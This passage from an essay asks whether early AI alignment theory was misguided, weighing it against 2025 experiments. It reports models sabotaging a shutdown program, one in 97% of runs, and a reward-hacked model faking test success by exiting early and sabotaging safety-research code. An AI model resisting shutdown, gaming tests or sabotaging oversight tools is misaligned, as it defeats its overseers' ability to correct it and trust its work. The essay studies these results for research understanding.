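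Two studies published in 2025 suggest that the early community's ideas spread unevenly. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay on and gather resources. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had disagreed over the same question in 2012. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They studied papers from 2020 onwards, so they cannot show whether the early community caused the split.

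### The case that it was a wrong turn

Critics of the early agenda can point out that the most capable AI systems came from deep learning, not from working out how an ideal agent should reason. Jamie Bernardi, one of the 17 experts, said that these systems get their abilities from huge amounts of training data and do not behave like the perfectly rational maximisers of the early theory. He suggested that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned this behaviour from people rather than derived it from its goals.

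Training on human judgements also worked better than much of the early writing suggested. Yudkowsky was probably right that any list of human values would leave out something vital, but a language model learns a great deal about those values from what people write, and developers can use this without defining them. Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in 2013 to expect something like this.

The agenda also narrowed the field's skills. The few people who worked on the problem became skilled in logic, and as late as 2016 MIRI had hardly anyone who could work on neural networks, the systems that mattered. If half a dozen of the early researchers had learned to train them in 2012, the field might have had its first experiments several years sooner.

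Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Deep learning's success shows that MIRI's theory did not describe the first powerful systems, but MIRI had never claimed that it would. Good behaviour from present models also does not show that the same training would control a much more capable one. Daniel Filan, another of the 17, pointed out that people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, and that expecting it to resemble language models might be the same mistake. *What just happened?* expresses hope for using agent foundations to align neural networks, a combination that it argues Christiano and MIRI both overlooked.

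### The case that it found real problems, and a test on shutdown

Defenders of the early work can point to behaviour that researchers have since observed. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, published an experiment in which they gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems and the ability to run commands on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. It could allow the shutdown or interfere with the shutdown program, for example by rewriting it.

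Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the program to finish the problems, in some cases even when their instructions said not to interfere. In the most extreme case, a model sabotaged it in 97% of runs.

*Corrigibility* and Omohundro's 2008 paper both explain why an agent would disable the shutdown. If it cares only about finishing the problems, disabling the shutdown is its best option. Both papers predicted this behaviour in an agent that nobody had told to protect itself, which is roughly what Schlatter and colleagues saw.

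But an agent of that kind would disable the shutdown every time, whereas the models' behaviour varied with the wording of the prompt. They resisted more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake, and less when the instruction to allow shutdown was clearer. Oddly, they were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put the rules a model should always follow, a result that nothing in the early theory predicts.

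Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. They examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same situation and thought the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still resisted after clearer instructions, so confusion may not explain every case.

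Another problem, which nobody in 2008 could have foreseen, is that language models learn from text that includes the alignment community's own writing, with its many stories of machines that refuse to be switched off. A model may resist shutdown partly because it has read that AI systems do. If so, the early work helped to cause the behaviour, which therefore cannot count as independent confirmation of that work.

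The experiment supports the early work's general warning that a system trained to finish tasks may treat being switched off as an obstacle, but it does not confirm the explanation, because the models' goals are unknown and may not be stable enough for the mathematics to apply.

### A test on reward hacking

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more surprising result in November 2025. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew were open to cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a signal that the testing software treated as success. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

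At about the same point in training, the model began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained on more complex tasks.

The early work predicted the cheating quite specifically. Orseau and Ring proved in 2011 that an agent that can seize its reward will often prefer to do so, and Dewey began from the same problem. *Concrete Problems* listed reward hacking as something to expect from ordinary machine learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues made the cheating more likely by supplying the documents, but other developers have seen models cheat on tests without them.

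None of these works said that learning to cheat on programming tests would make a system sabotage research. An agent that cares only about reward has no reason to sabotage anything unless doing so increases its reward.

The remedy fits a theory of incentives even less well. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same, so reward alone cannot explain the drop.

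Yudkowsky's point to Hibbard in 2006, that training examples can fit more than one rule, comes closer. A model rewarded for cheating might learn "cheat on these tests" or something more like "act against what people want". Permission to cheat makes the second rule a poor fit, because the model is no longer going against anyone's wishes. This explains the result reasonably well in hindsight, but it would not have been enough to predict which rule the model would learn, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had to train the model to find out.
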